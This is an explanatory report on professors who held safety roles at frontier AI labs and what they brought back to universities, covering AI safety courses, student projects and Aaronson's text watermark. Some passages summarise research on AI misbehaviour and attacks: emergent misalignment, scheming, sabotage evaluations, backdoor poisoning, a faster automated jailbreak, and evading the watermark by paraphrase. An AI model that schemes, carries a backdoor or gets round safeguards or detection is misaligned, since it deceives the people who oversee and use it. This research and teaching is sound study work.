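# What professors brought back to universities from safety roles at frontier AI labs

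## The professors, their lab roles and what counts as brought back

Since 2022, several computer science professors have taken on safety work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some took leave from their universities, and others kept their posts and split their time. The frontier labs are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their best-known products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network picks each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

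At frontier labs, alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Evaluation teams test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Board members review the company's safety decisions. Much of this safety work is preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system competent across a broad range of domains. The term "lab role" covers any such work by a professor, whether on leave, part time or as a board member.

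A professor inside a lab can see unreleased models and learn which problems worry the people who build them. Back on campus, that experience might lead to a new course, a new research question or a way for students to find jobs, or it might lead to very little. Safety research that follows a lab role may not result from it, because a lab has good reason to pick a professor who already cares about safety, and that professor's university would probably have got some safety research anyway. The same difficulty arises for academic research as a whole. If professors study what the labs care about, the labs may have influenced them ("mirroring"), or both may be reacting to the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

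### Seven professors and their dates

The last column of the table shows whether, in autumn 2026, each professor was back at the university, working both jobs, or still away.

| Professor | University | Lab role | Dates | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Aaronson | University of Texas at Austin | OpenAI, theory of alignment | June 2022 to summer 2024 | Returned |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | Anthropic, head of a team on alignment evaluations | June 2023 to October 2024 | Returned |
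| Roger Grosse | University of Toronto | Anthropic, alignment researcher | Start date not given; in post August 2026 | Dual role |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard University | OpenAI, alignment and safety researcher | Part time since fall 2025; may have started earlier | Dual role |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | OpenAI, board member | Since August 2024 | Dual role |
| Sam Bowman | New York University (NYU) | Anthropic, technical safety researcher | Start date not given; in post September 2026 | Not returned |
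| Aleksander Madry | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | OpenAI, head of Preparedness, then research on reasoning | 2023 to May 2026; return announced October 2026 | Not returned |

Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, spent two years at OpenAI, though some directories list only one. The shorter figure probably comes from his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, in which he announced a one-year leave. In *Openness on OpenAI*, posted in May 2024, a week after the second of the two people who had recruited him resigned, he wrote of a two-year leave that would end that summer. He gave the same length in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk from October 2025. In 2022 he planned to work mostly from home in Texas during the leave and to keep 30 percent of his time for the university's Quantum Information Center, his students and his postdocs.

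Duvenaud's curriculum vitae lists him at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, leading a team of five that built evaluations to meet commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. He had been on the Toronto faculty since 2016 and kept that post while at Anthropic. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, he settled on "extended sabbatical" as the name for his time at the company.

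Grosse, Barak and Kolter still hold both their university and lab posts, so none of them has returned from a lab. Grosse describes himself as an associate professor at Toronto and a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour in a model. Barak says he has worked part time at both Harvard and OpenAI since the fall of 2025, but he does not say when he first joined OpenAI. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he acknowledged a potential conflict of interest in teaching AI safety at Harvard while working on OpenAI's alignment team.

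Kolter's role differs because a director oversees research rather than carrying it out. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to its board on August 8, 2024, when he already headed Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety decisions. By September 2026 he chaired the committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board it belongs to. A professor in such a post could bring back to a university knowledge of how a lab governs itself, but the post is a less obvious source of experimental methods.

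Bowman and Madry have not come back. Bowman is officially still an associate professor at NYU, on long-term leave. But his biography in the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* refers to the time "when I was active at NYU", and the dates given for the research group he led there end in 2024. He doesn't give a date for his start at Anthropic.

Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which evaluates models for catastrophic risks, in 2023, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, but the company told CNBC, in a report that NBC Connecticut carried, that he would continue to do core safety work. He left in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. In October he announced that he was returning to OpenAI to work on safety questions with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.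 Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) describes him as still on leave from his MIT professorship. In the post that La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduces, Madry wrote that his departure "became more of a sabbatical", meaning time away from OpenAI rather than from the university, as the word normally means for a professor.

The differences in status affect what anyone can learn from each case. Aaronson and Duvenaud have finished their lab roles, so a change in their teaching or research can at least be compared with the dates of those roles. Barak and Grosse still work for both a lab and a university, so their papers and lectures may draw on both jobs. Bowman and Madry could still have influenced their universities while on leave, through students or a group that kept meeting, but this becomes less likely the longer they are away.

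### Three conditions

A course, a research question or a hiring link counts as brought back if it was new to the university, traces to the lab role, and would probably not have arrived without that role. Dropping any one of these conditions would make the count include many things the labs had little to do with.

To count as brought back, something must be new to the university, though it need not be new to the world. A problem that alignment researchers have discussed for years can still be new to a theory group in Austin. The strong AI safety group around Kolter in 2026 is not enough to show that his seat on OpenAI's board brought something back. In 2023, a year before his appointment, his team had already shown that automated optimization could get past the safeguards on large language models. OpenAI cited that line of research when it explained why it wanted him, so the research helped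 lead to the role. A professor's name on a paper also doesn't place the work at the university. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024) is on Duvenaud's publication list, but he co-wrote it while running his team at Anthropic, so it is a product of the lab and reaches Toronto only if people there take it up.

Timing is weak evidence of where an idea came from, so the second condition requires a traceable link to the lab. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which Duvenaud wrote with Dami Choi and Yonadav Shavit, came out as a preprint in July 2023. Its subject is clearly relevant to AI oversight, but Duvenaud had joined Anthropic only the month before, so he and his co-authors must have done most of the work before he got there. Another of his papers, from 2024, concerns numerical predictions from language models and has no visible connection with the evaluations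 he was running at the time.

These professors also had other ties to industry. Duvenaud was a visiting researcher at Google Brain from 2020 to 2022 and advised Cohere, a language model company, until the month he started at Anthropic. Kolter was chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, when he joined OpenAI's board. Barak had been a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. An idea from industry that appeared in one of their research groups could have come from these other ties rather than from the professor's safety role at a frontier lab.

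A professor's own account of where a research question came from is good evidence of a link to the lab role, especially if it was written before the result. Aaronson wrote such an account in May 2024, with some months of his leave left. He said he expected to turn part of his academic work toward problems between theoretical computer science and AI safety, recruit students for them and apply for grants. By his October 2025 talk, he had a three-year grant and was building a group at UT Austin. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and not from OpenAI, so the lab role is at most one cause among others.

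The count is probably too low because it includes only what an outsider can trace. Aaronson signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI and warned his readers in 2022 not to expect proprietary information from him. If something a professor learned under such an agreement influenced their choice of research topic, and they never said so, an outsider would have no way to trace it.

### What would have come anyway

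The third condition is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened at the university if the professor had not taken the lab role. The best available substitute is what the professor was doing and planning to do before the role began.

Aaronson looks like a good case on that test. He had known since about 2005 of the people who worried about AI risk, but he mostly avoided the subject for 15 years, which he later called a huge mistake. When he left for OpenAI, he planned to return afterwards to full-time teaching and "quantum stuff", and his plan did not include an alignment group.

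Aaronson might, however, have come to AI safety without working at OpenAI. He attributes his change of mind to GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, two OpenAI systems that anyone could read about from Texas, and not to anything he saw inside the company. Answering a reader in 2024, he said he was unsure whether his two years there had changed his overall view of the importance of AI safety, although his more detailed views had changed. Paul Christiano, whom he had taught as an undergraduate at MIT, had already brought ideas from complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) into AI safety, and Aaronson wrote that he was following in his student's footsteps. What he said he lacked was a concrete technical question on which he had an unusual angle, and he had told his readers that he had a terrible record of working on things merely because he felt he should. An invitation and two years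 of contact with alignment researchers could plausibly have remedied that. He would probably have had the motive anyway, but the group in Austin probably would not exist in its present form without his time at OpenAI.

Toronto is a harder case. Duvenaud told Filan that around 2017 he and Grosse, who had been writing papers together since 2013, decided they were "finally going to actually try to contribute to AI safety", and that both took on PhD students. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so a job there could not have led them to recruit those students. Duvenaud says the gradual effort to do more safety work led to his sabbatical at Anthropic. Both groups had safety students in 2025 and both professors had worked for Anthropic, but it would be wrong to conclude that the groups' safety work started there.

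Still, the sabbatical appears to have made some difference. Duvenaud said in the same interview that he had previously been a mainstream academic with an interest in AGI, someone the safety community hoped would join and lend it legitimacy, and that only now did he have a serious body of technical work to talk about. His publication list fits this account. The titles from 2017 to 2022 mostly concern generative models, differential equations and the tuning of training settings. The closest to safety are a few on undesirable associations in word embeddings (numerical representations of words) and on explaining what classifiers do. His papers on flattery by language models, ways around their safeguards, and sabotage all date from 2024. The list cannot show what his students were working on in the meantime, and a professor who had stayed in Toronto after the release of ChatGPT might well have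 moved in the same direction, though more slowly and without a lab's models to experiment on.

The condition therefore has to apply to each item separately, not to a professor's whole career. Toronto's interest in AI safety and the first students who came for it do not meet the condition. A research question that Duvenaud or Grosse first encountered at Anthropic could meet it, as could a method that depended on access to the company's models. Even item by item, the condition is difficult to apply to Grosse, because he now works on alignment at both Toronto and Anthropic and has not said when the second job began.

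## Courses taught by professors with lab roles

Courses are easier to trace than research ideas because most syllabi are public and dated. At least two of the seven professors have taught a full course on alignment or AI safety: Grosse at Toronto in winter 2024, and Barak at Harvard in fall 2025. Barak's course left much fuller records, including lecture videos, student projects and the official evaluation.

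### Grosse's alignment course at Toronto

Grosse asked his students what would happen if AI research succeeded. Most of today's harms from AI, he wrote, come from systems doing what their makers intended, as when a company analyzes data from millions of consumers and erodes their privacy. He called those harms pressing but devoted the course to the problems AGI would add. An AGI system might have abilities in biotechnology or hacking that nobody had thought to test for, and it might pursue goals without human oversight.

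Roughly the first half of the term dealt with idealized models of powerful AI, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet. One is the optimal planner, an imaginary agent that always finds the best action for its goal. Another is universal induction, a mathematical method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real machine could carry out either in full, but mathematicians can often describe precisely how such a system would behave and test whether their conclusions change under different assumptions.

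The second half covered language models. Students learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. They also studied mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Grosse added a less common topic, using social choice theory to combine many people's preferences into one standard for a model.

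The University of Toronto (2024) listed two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a final project as assignments. Students presented and discussed papers on topics well covered in the published literature, such as interpretability. Grosse lectured on the other topics because many of the founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms hard for newcomers to absorb or evaluate. He warned the class that the course's organization would be very experimental and thanked them for being guinea pigs.

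As far as Grosse knew, this was the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university, and three of the other four were from the previous six months. If he was right, several universities started such courses in the second half of 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. That counts against giving Anthropic much credit for the Toronto course, as does the fact that Grosse had been trying to contribute to AI safety since about 2017. The half of the course on idealized agents also draws on a theoretical literature much older than Anthropic. The company's influence is more plausible in the half on language models, because its researchers have worked on most of the techniques, but nothing public ties a particular lecture to Grosse's job there.

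### Barak's AI safety course at Harvard

In *Call for suggestions* (2025), Barak asked readers for topics for his course, CS 2881R, and said he wanted about 80 percent of it to be technical. He also hoped to borrow lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, and to use the course as an excuse to learn recent research. An employee of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, recommended spending much of the course on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims to get past training and testing. Barak gave a session to the subject and brought in Redwood's Buck Shlegeris to help teach it.

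The course drew interest forms from 274 people, but Barak capped enrollment to keep discussion workable and computing costs down. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he told prospective students that anyone at Harvard or MIT who wanted a place had to submit a "homework zero" by August 4, a month before the first lecture. The staff then chose among applicants based on their score, interest and background.

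Homework zero was a replication of emergent misalignment, a finding published earlier that year. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also gave dangerous advice and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

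In the same paper, the wider misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain it. The model apparently generalized from harming users who had not asked for anything unsafe to behaving harmfully on other subjects.

Barak had applicants follow a later version by Turner and colleagues (2025), who produced the same effect with other training data, such as bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Small models are cheap enough to train for a homework assignment, and Barak offered to reimburse up to $40 of computing costs. Betley and his co-authors did not work for a frontier lab and their paper was public, so a professor without a lab role could have set the same task.

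The course had 13 weekly sessions of nearly three hours each. Before each session, students read papers on a shared platform and commented on them. In most weeks, a group of volunteers also presented a small experiment on the topic. The first week's group tested the reverse of emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a model with a "good persona" and measuring how it did on other tasks. Barak wrote in September that he found failed experiments useful too, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product.

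Barak taught most of the early lectures and brought in guests for many of the later ones. The schedule for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) and a list of confirmed speakers that Barak posted online give eleven outside guests between them:

- OpenAI: Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Ronnie Chatterji (the company's chief economist) and Ziad Reslan (product policy)
- Anthropic: Nicholas Carlini, Jack Lindsey and Keri Warr
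- Google DeepMind: Neel Nanda
- METR, which measures how capable AI systems are: Joel Becker
- Redwood Research: Buck Shlegeris
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception: Marius Hobbhahn

Eight of the eleven worked for a frontier lab. Carlini and Warr taught the session on security, which covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) and how to protect a model's weights from theft. Four of the lab researchers shared one session on interpretability.

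### Student projects

The assignments centred on replication. For the midterm, students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a small variation, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project, groups of two to four either extended such a replication or tried something more open-ended. Barak reimbursed about $50 per group for the midterm and up to $500 for the final, though most groups spent much less. Each group then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. The head teaching fellow, who ran much of this, liked replication partly because it is hard to do but easy to check by seeing whether students reproduced the paper's main figure.

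Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) has 19 entries. One group tested Anthropic's claim that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have injected into their internal activity. The students reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 20 percent accuracy, but it was fragile when they changed the prompt. The model was better at judging the injected concept's strength, with up to 70 percent accuracy.

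Another group looked at backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of the same Llama model on data with different shares of poisoned examples. They found a sharp threshold around 3.6 percent, where the backdoor worked half the time. Near that point, identical training data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others.

Other students sped up the automated attack on language models that Kolter's team had published in 2023. Their version ran 43 times faster and succeeded about as often. It still worked on Google's Gemma 3 models with one to four billion parameters, but those with 12 billion or more resisted it. Another project, less close to the labs' own research, tested five models on drafting civil complaints for people without a lawyer. The models made up case law at rates from 5 percent to over 30 percent.

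Students had about a month for these projects, so the numbers are preliminary, but the projects suggest a useful division of labour. The head teaching fellow observed that many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics could find out when such results fail to hold and how specific the claims are. The introspection project tested an Anthropic result this way, using a model that anyone can download.

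### How students rated the course

In the official evaluation that Harvard (2025) compiled in December, students gave the course a mean overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. The evaluation records 44 responses from a class of 65, but only 35 students answered the question about the course overall, so the 4.43 comes from just over half the class. The head teaching fellow gave the number of official responses as 35, apparently taking the count from that question. He also sent out his own questionnaire, which 21 of 69 students completed. Neither he nor Harvard explains why the two class sizes differ.

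The comparison with the department favors the course a little, because students had to compete for a place and were probably more motivated than the average class. They were less happy with how the course was run. The score for feedback on their work, 3.59, was slightly below the department's 3.68. Several students complained that the staff had announced the final project too late, and one complained that course materials were spread over too many websites. Some wanted more technical depth. Barak had worried about this in September, when he wrote that the lectures were sometimes more philosophical than technical, even though the projects and experiments were technical.

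The guest speakers were the most popular part of the course. One student wrote that the course gave a sense of the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and another wrote that Harvard was the only place to get such lecturers. But the speakers also drew the sharpest criticism. One student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and should have encouraged the class to question the guests' work. The same student objected to putting nearly every meeting on YouTube, arguing that people avoid controversial arguments on camera.

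That criticism appears more than once in the evaluation in identical words, so it should count as one person's view. Of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics, 27 said they felt comfortable expressing their views. But other students had similar concerns to the critic's. In the head teaching fellow's questionnaire, students expressed a reasonably strong wish for more time to question the speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims, and a few students thought the recordings had dampened discussion. The two findings are compatible, because a student may feel free to disagree with a speaker but not get the time to do it.

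### Barak's conflict of interest

Barak disclosed his OpenAI job on the course page and invited anyone with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. Class discussions covered models from several companies, and he encouraged students to use several companies' models in their own work. He said he would consider the course a great success if its graduates went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

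Barak said he was trying to invite a range of speakers so that the course would not present only OpenAI's perspective, but that speakers from OpenAI were easier for him to get. He also knew some of OpenAI's work better than other people's, and gave as examples deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. In September he was not yet sure how well he was balancing the course, and he expected to hear from the students at the end.

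Barak's measures deal fairly well with one kind of bias, a preference for OpenAI over its rivals. Seven of the eleven guests came from other organizations, and the student who used the word "gospel" complained about industry work in general and did not suggest that Barak favoured his employer. A speaker from Anthropic does little to correct a bias toward the labs as a group, since researchers at competing labs share many assumptions about which problems matter and whether building these systems is a good idea. Some readers of the head teaching fellow's account raised similar concerns online. One worried that courses so close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, though the fall 2025 schedule included a session on that subject, with readings on both sides. Another thought the arrangement acceptable as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable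 people consider working for an AI company irresponsible.

Some of the speakers changed when the course ran again in fall 2026. According to the notes Barak (2026) has been posting, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones gave the lecture on the economics of AI, which OpenAI's chief economist had given the year before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI and has criticized it, took the session on self-improving AI. Carlini returned to talk about the hacking abilities of AI systems, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was scheduled for October 8. The early part of the term had more speakers from outside the labs than the first version of the course did, though Barak hasn't said whether the criticism influenced these choices.

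### Similar courses at other universities

Professors at other universities taught AI safety before Barak did, and their course pages list no safety role at a frontier lab. That is weak evidence that they had none, because professors don't usually list industry ties on a course page.

Elad Hazan's Princeton course, *AI Safety & Alignment*, is the earliest of these. He recalled in mid-2025 that he had taught it two years before, which fits a reading list that stops in 2023. The list labels 16 items as the work of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. It also includes an influence functions paper with Grosse as first author, and a section of writing by critics of the idea that AI poses an extreme risk.

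Peter Henderson taught a later version, Princeton's *COS 598A*, in spring 2025. It is the best course to compare with Harvard's because both full schedules are public and the courses ran within a year of each other.

| Subject | Harvard, fall 2025 | Princeton, spring 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on models | Two guests from Anthropic | Student debates on recent papers, many of them about jailbreaks |
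| Interpretability | Four guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Student debates on papers from a list of about 30 |
| Rules for model behaviour | Sessions on model specifications and content policies, the latter with a guest from OpenAI | Readings on human values and whose values a model should follow |
| Economic effects | OpenAI's chief economist | Readings by academic economists, including Daron Acemoglu |
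| Law | Regulation and audits as part of one session | A session on liability, concentration of power and regulation |

The core readings overlap far more than the speakers do. Three papers appear on the Harvard list and on both Princeton lists. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 how to train an AI system from human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used that approach in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. That same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced much of the human feedback with an AI system's judgments, guided by a written set of principles. Professors can assign these papers without a job at a lab, and would find it hard to teach modern alignment methods without them, because the labs did much of the original work. All five papers that Barak assigned before his session on training came from companies: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and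 two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Henderson's students spent much of their time debating papers. Each time, one student presented a paper, two others defended it and two more attacked it, as conference reviewers would. The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate. Half of the Harvard critic's complaint was that nobody pressed the guests, and a format like this would have helped. One of the replies to Barak's call for suggestions had recommended Henderson's debates.

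Less detail is available on the other courses, but they cover similar subjects. The schedule from Stanford (2024) shows that Max Lamparth's CS120 at Stanford was running by fall 2024, a year before the Harvard course. It lists lectures on reward functions and human preferences, and a focus on interpretability, robustness and evaluations. The schedule from Stanford (2025) opens with the same topics in the same order.

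Yu-Xiang Wang taught *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) at the University of California, San Diego, in the same term as Barak. The course had free access to a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines. Its outline covered generative AI, its risks and how to reduce them, and watermarking, which uses hidden statistical signals to identify AI-generated text and made up a third of the outline. Scott Niekum's *CS 690S* (2026) at UMass concentrates on machine learning methods for aligning an AI system's objectives with human values. In summer 2026, three instructors offered *AI Safety* (2026) at the University of Tübingen in Germany, a lecture course with exercises on language models and AI agents.

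### What the lab roles added

Barak was already teaching AI safety in April 2023, when he gave a three-hour lecture on it in his course on the foundations of deep learning. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), he described risks ranging from self-driving car failures to the loss of human control over AI, and asked when a more capable system is also more dangerous. He drew on his own field, theoretical computer science, especially the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

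He illustrated the principle with a formula from a talk by Kolter. Suppose a person needs time *g* to solve a problem alone and time *v* to check a proposed solution, and a model's answer is right with probability *p*. Someone who always asks the model first spends *v* on checking and, if the answer is wrong, another *g* on solving the problem, for an average of *v* + (1 − *p*)*g*. This is less than *g* whenever *v* is less than *pg*, so a model that is often wrong can still save time if its answers are quick to check. Kolter gave the talk more than a year before he joined OpenAI's board, so the exchange of ideas between these two professors didn't depend on their lab roles.

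The 2023 lecture suggests that Barak would probably have taught more on AI safety eventually, even without OpenAI. He also based the format of CS 2881R on his deep learning course. Harvard had other ways to get such teaching, too. By 2026 the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's public policy school, was expanding its own teaching on AI, according to Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026). In spring the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan taught a course on AI and national security. That summer the school hired Stephen Casper from MIT to teach methods courses and electives on AI governance. These courses would not replace a technical course in computer science, but they show how quickly demand was growing.

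Barak's work at OpenAI influenced the contents of his course more than the decision to offer it. The 2023 lecture has nothing comparable to the 2025 sessions on model specifications and content policies, which cover how a company decides what its models may do and gets them to comply. Barak said that he knew this material especially well because of his work. Henderson's syllabus, from the same year, has readings on values but no session on a lab's own rules. In the Harvard session, students wrote their own specifications, and Barak said that some of the discussion might inform his thinking about changes to OpenAI's. The session on specifications is the best candidate in either course for something brought back from a lab, because it is new to the university, traces to the lab role by Barak's own account, and would probably have taken a different form without that role.

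Barak's role at OpenAI mattered less for getting guest speakers than it first appears. When he wrote that OpenAI staff were easier for him to get, a reader, Aaron Scher, replied that many AI safety programs attract good speakers from across the field and that cold emails often work. Barak answered that he was getting excellent people from elsewhere too, but that at OpenAI he had a higher success rate and some inside knowledge of who would suit a particular lecture. He wanted each guest to build on what students had already seen, not just give a standard talk.

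Other courses partly support Scher's view. Carlini spoke to Henderson's class at Princeton in April 2025, five months before he spoke at Harvard. Barak had been a guest there in March, when he presented OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment to Princeton students before his own course existed. The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak in CS 153, a course of 500 students on the AI industry whose two instructors came from business. Eleven guests in one term is still a lot for a safety course, and probably more than most professors could arrange, but Barak was already well connected in academia and industry.

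His job may have attracted students as well. In notes on the first lecture written with Siwek and Wang, Jay Chooi, who helped run a student AI safety group at Harvard, said he was taking the class because Barak was an industry expert and he liked Barak's views on the subject. A course from a professor with no such job might have drawn fewer than 274 interest forms, but it is hard to say how many fewer because so many students wanted to learn about AI in 2025.

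Much of the credit also belongs to people with no lab role. The head teaching fellow solicited project ideas, met most of the groups and, by his own account, spent a great deal of time on the course. One student claimed in the evaluation that a single teaching fellow had done most of the work. A university planning a similar course would need someone like that at least as much as a professor with contacts at OpenAI. The head teaching fellow thought a very similar course could work without famous guests, but he doubted that it would have gone as well with only undergraduates, because it relied on students who cared more about the material than about their grades.

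He published the course materials for other universities to use, and said that some conversations about similar courses had already started. In a comment on his account of the course, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds Aaronson's group in Austin, invited faculty and graduate students at research universities to express interest in running a version of the seminar. The grantmaker said the organization might be able to help with administrative costs. It is unclear whether anyone has taken up the offer, or whether Grosse has taught his Toronto course again since winter 2024.

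Material from both courses has nevertheless reached students in another. In September 2026 Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at Toronto, began teaching a graduate course on the mathematics of AI safety with room for 60 students. Its Fields Institute page, *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), recommends lecture notes by Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell. Liokumovich grades students on a research project, as Barak partly did, and his topics include scalable oversight and jailbreaks. But much of his syllabus is closer to the first half of Grosse's, with weeks on decision theory, mathematical models of agency and formal guarantees of safety.

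## Watermarking text from language models

Aaronson's best-known work from his time at OpenAI is a text watermark that only someone with a secret key can detect. University researchers were publishing on the same problem within months of his first public description of it. Their papers are dated and cite the work they drew on, so readers can check how much his role at the lab influenced university research.

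In an April 2023 interview with Filan, Aaronson said the idea came to him in the summer of 2022, partly because trolls on his blog were impersonating other people very convincingly. GPT would make such impersonation easier, along with propaganda, spam and cheating on term papers, all of which depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text.

He considered two other ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI could store everything its models wrote and let people check a text against the record, but a clever user might learn what other people had asked for. It could also train a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing. Classifiers did better than chance, but they flagged parts of the Bible as machine-written, and detection gets harder as models get better at imitating people.

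### How the scheme picks a token

A language model's network only supplies the probabilities for the next token, and ordinary software makes the random draw. Aaronson left the network and its probabilities alone and changed only the draw. In place of random numbers he used a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key but which the key's holder can recompute at any time. The new draw has three steps:

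1. The model gives each candidate token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ.
2. The pseudorandom function takes the last few tokens, the candidate and the key, and returns a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. In 2023 Aaronson was using runs of five tokens, which means four earlier tokens plus the candidate.
3. The software raises each *r*ᵢ to the power 1/*p*ᵢ and outputs the token with the largest result.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the function gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. The first token's value is 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37, and the second's is 0.8^(1/0.3), or about 0.48, so the second token is chosen even though it was less likely. The function returns different numbers after different text, and overall the first token is chosen 70 percent of the time.

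That 70 percent is exact. For any value *x* between 0 and 1, token *j*'s result is below *x* whenever *r*ⱼ is below *x*^*p*ⱼ. Because *r*ⱼ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability *x*^*p*ⱼ. The probability density of token *i*'s result at *x* is the derivative, *p*ᵢ*x*^(*p*ᵢ − 1). Token *i* then wins only if all the other results are below *x*, which has probability *x*^(1 − *p*ᵢ) because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*ᵢ. Multiplying the two expressions cancels the powers of *x* and leaves *p*ᵢ. Integrating over *x* from 0 to 1 gives *p*ᵢ again, which is the probability the model assigned to token *i*.

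Fu (2024) points out in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* that the rule is equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to sample by adding random noise to the logarithm of each probability and choosing the option with the largest sum. Researchers therefore usually call the rule the Gumbel scheme.

### How the detector works

A teacher who suspects that a model wrote an essay has the text but not the prompt, so they can't work out the probabilities the model assigned. Someone with the key can still recompute *r* for every token in the text. Winning tokens tend to have a high *r*, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − *r*) over the whole text. In text without the watermark, *r* behaves like a random number and each token adds 1 on average. The winning token in the example, with an *r* of 0.8, adds about 1.61.

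The lower the probability *p* the model gave a token, the further the token's average score rises above 1. The winning result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the winner's *r* is that result raised to the power *p*. If *p* is close to 1, the power changes almost nothing, and *r* is still about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If *p* is small, *r* ends up close to 1 and the score is high. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1.5 on average, and one with probability 1/10 adds about 2.9. For the two tokens in the example, the average is about 1.45.

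The watermark is therefore weak in low-entropy text, where one next token is far more likely than any other. Aaronson's example was "The ball rolls down the", which GPT would complete with "hill" more than 99 percent of the time. When one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the average score is about 1.05, hardly more than in text with no watermark.

A longer text can make up for this, but slowly. The excess over 1 accumulates in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. To put the expected total four standard deviations above the unmarked average, a detector needs about 80 tokens if each adds 1.45 and nearly 7,000 if each adds 1.05. In Aaronson's theorem, the number of tokens needed likewise grows with 1/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token, but only with the logarithm of the confidence required.

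In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice to detect the watermark. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had already built a working prototype. Because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, changing a few words or reordering paragraphs leaves most of it intact. Shorter runs would survive editing better but make the model's overused word combinations easier to notice, so Aaronson wanted a length in between. He had no defence against a student who had another model paraphrase the essay, or who asked for it in French and ran it through a translation program.

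### The claim of no loss in quality

Aaronson said that the scheme does not reduce the quality of the text. But Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) counts it among the schemes that systematically bias a model's output, and reports prompts for which the bias was easy to see.

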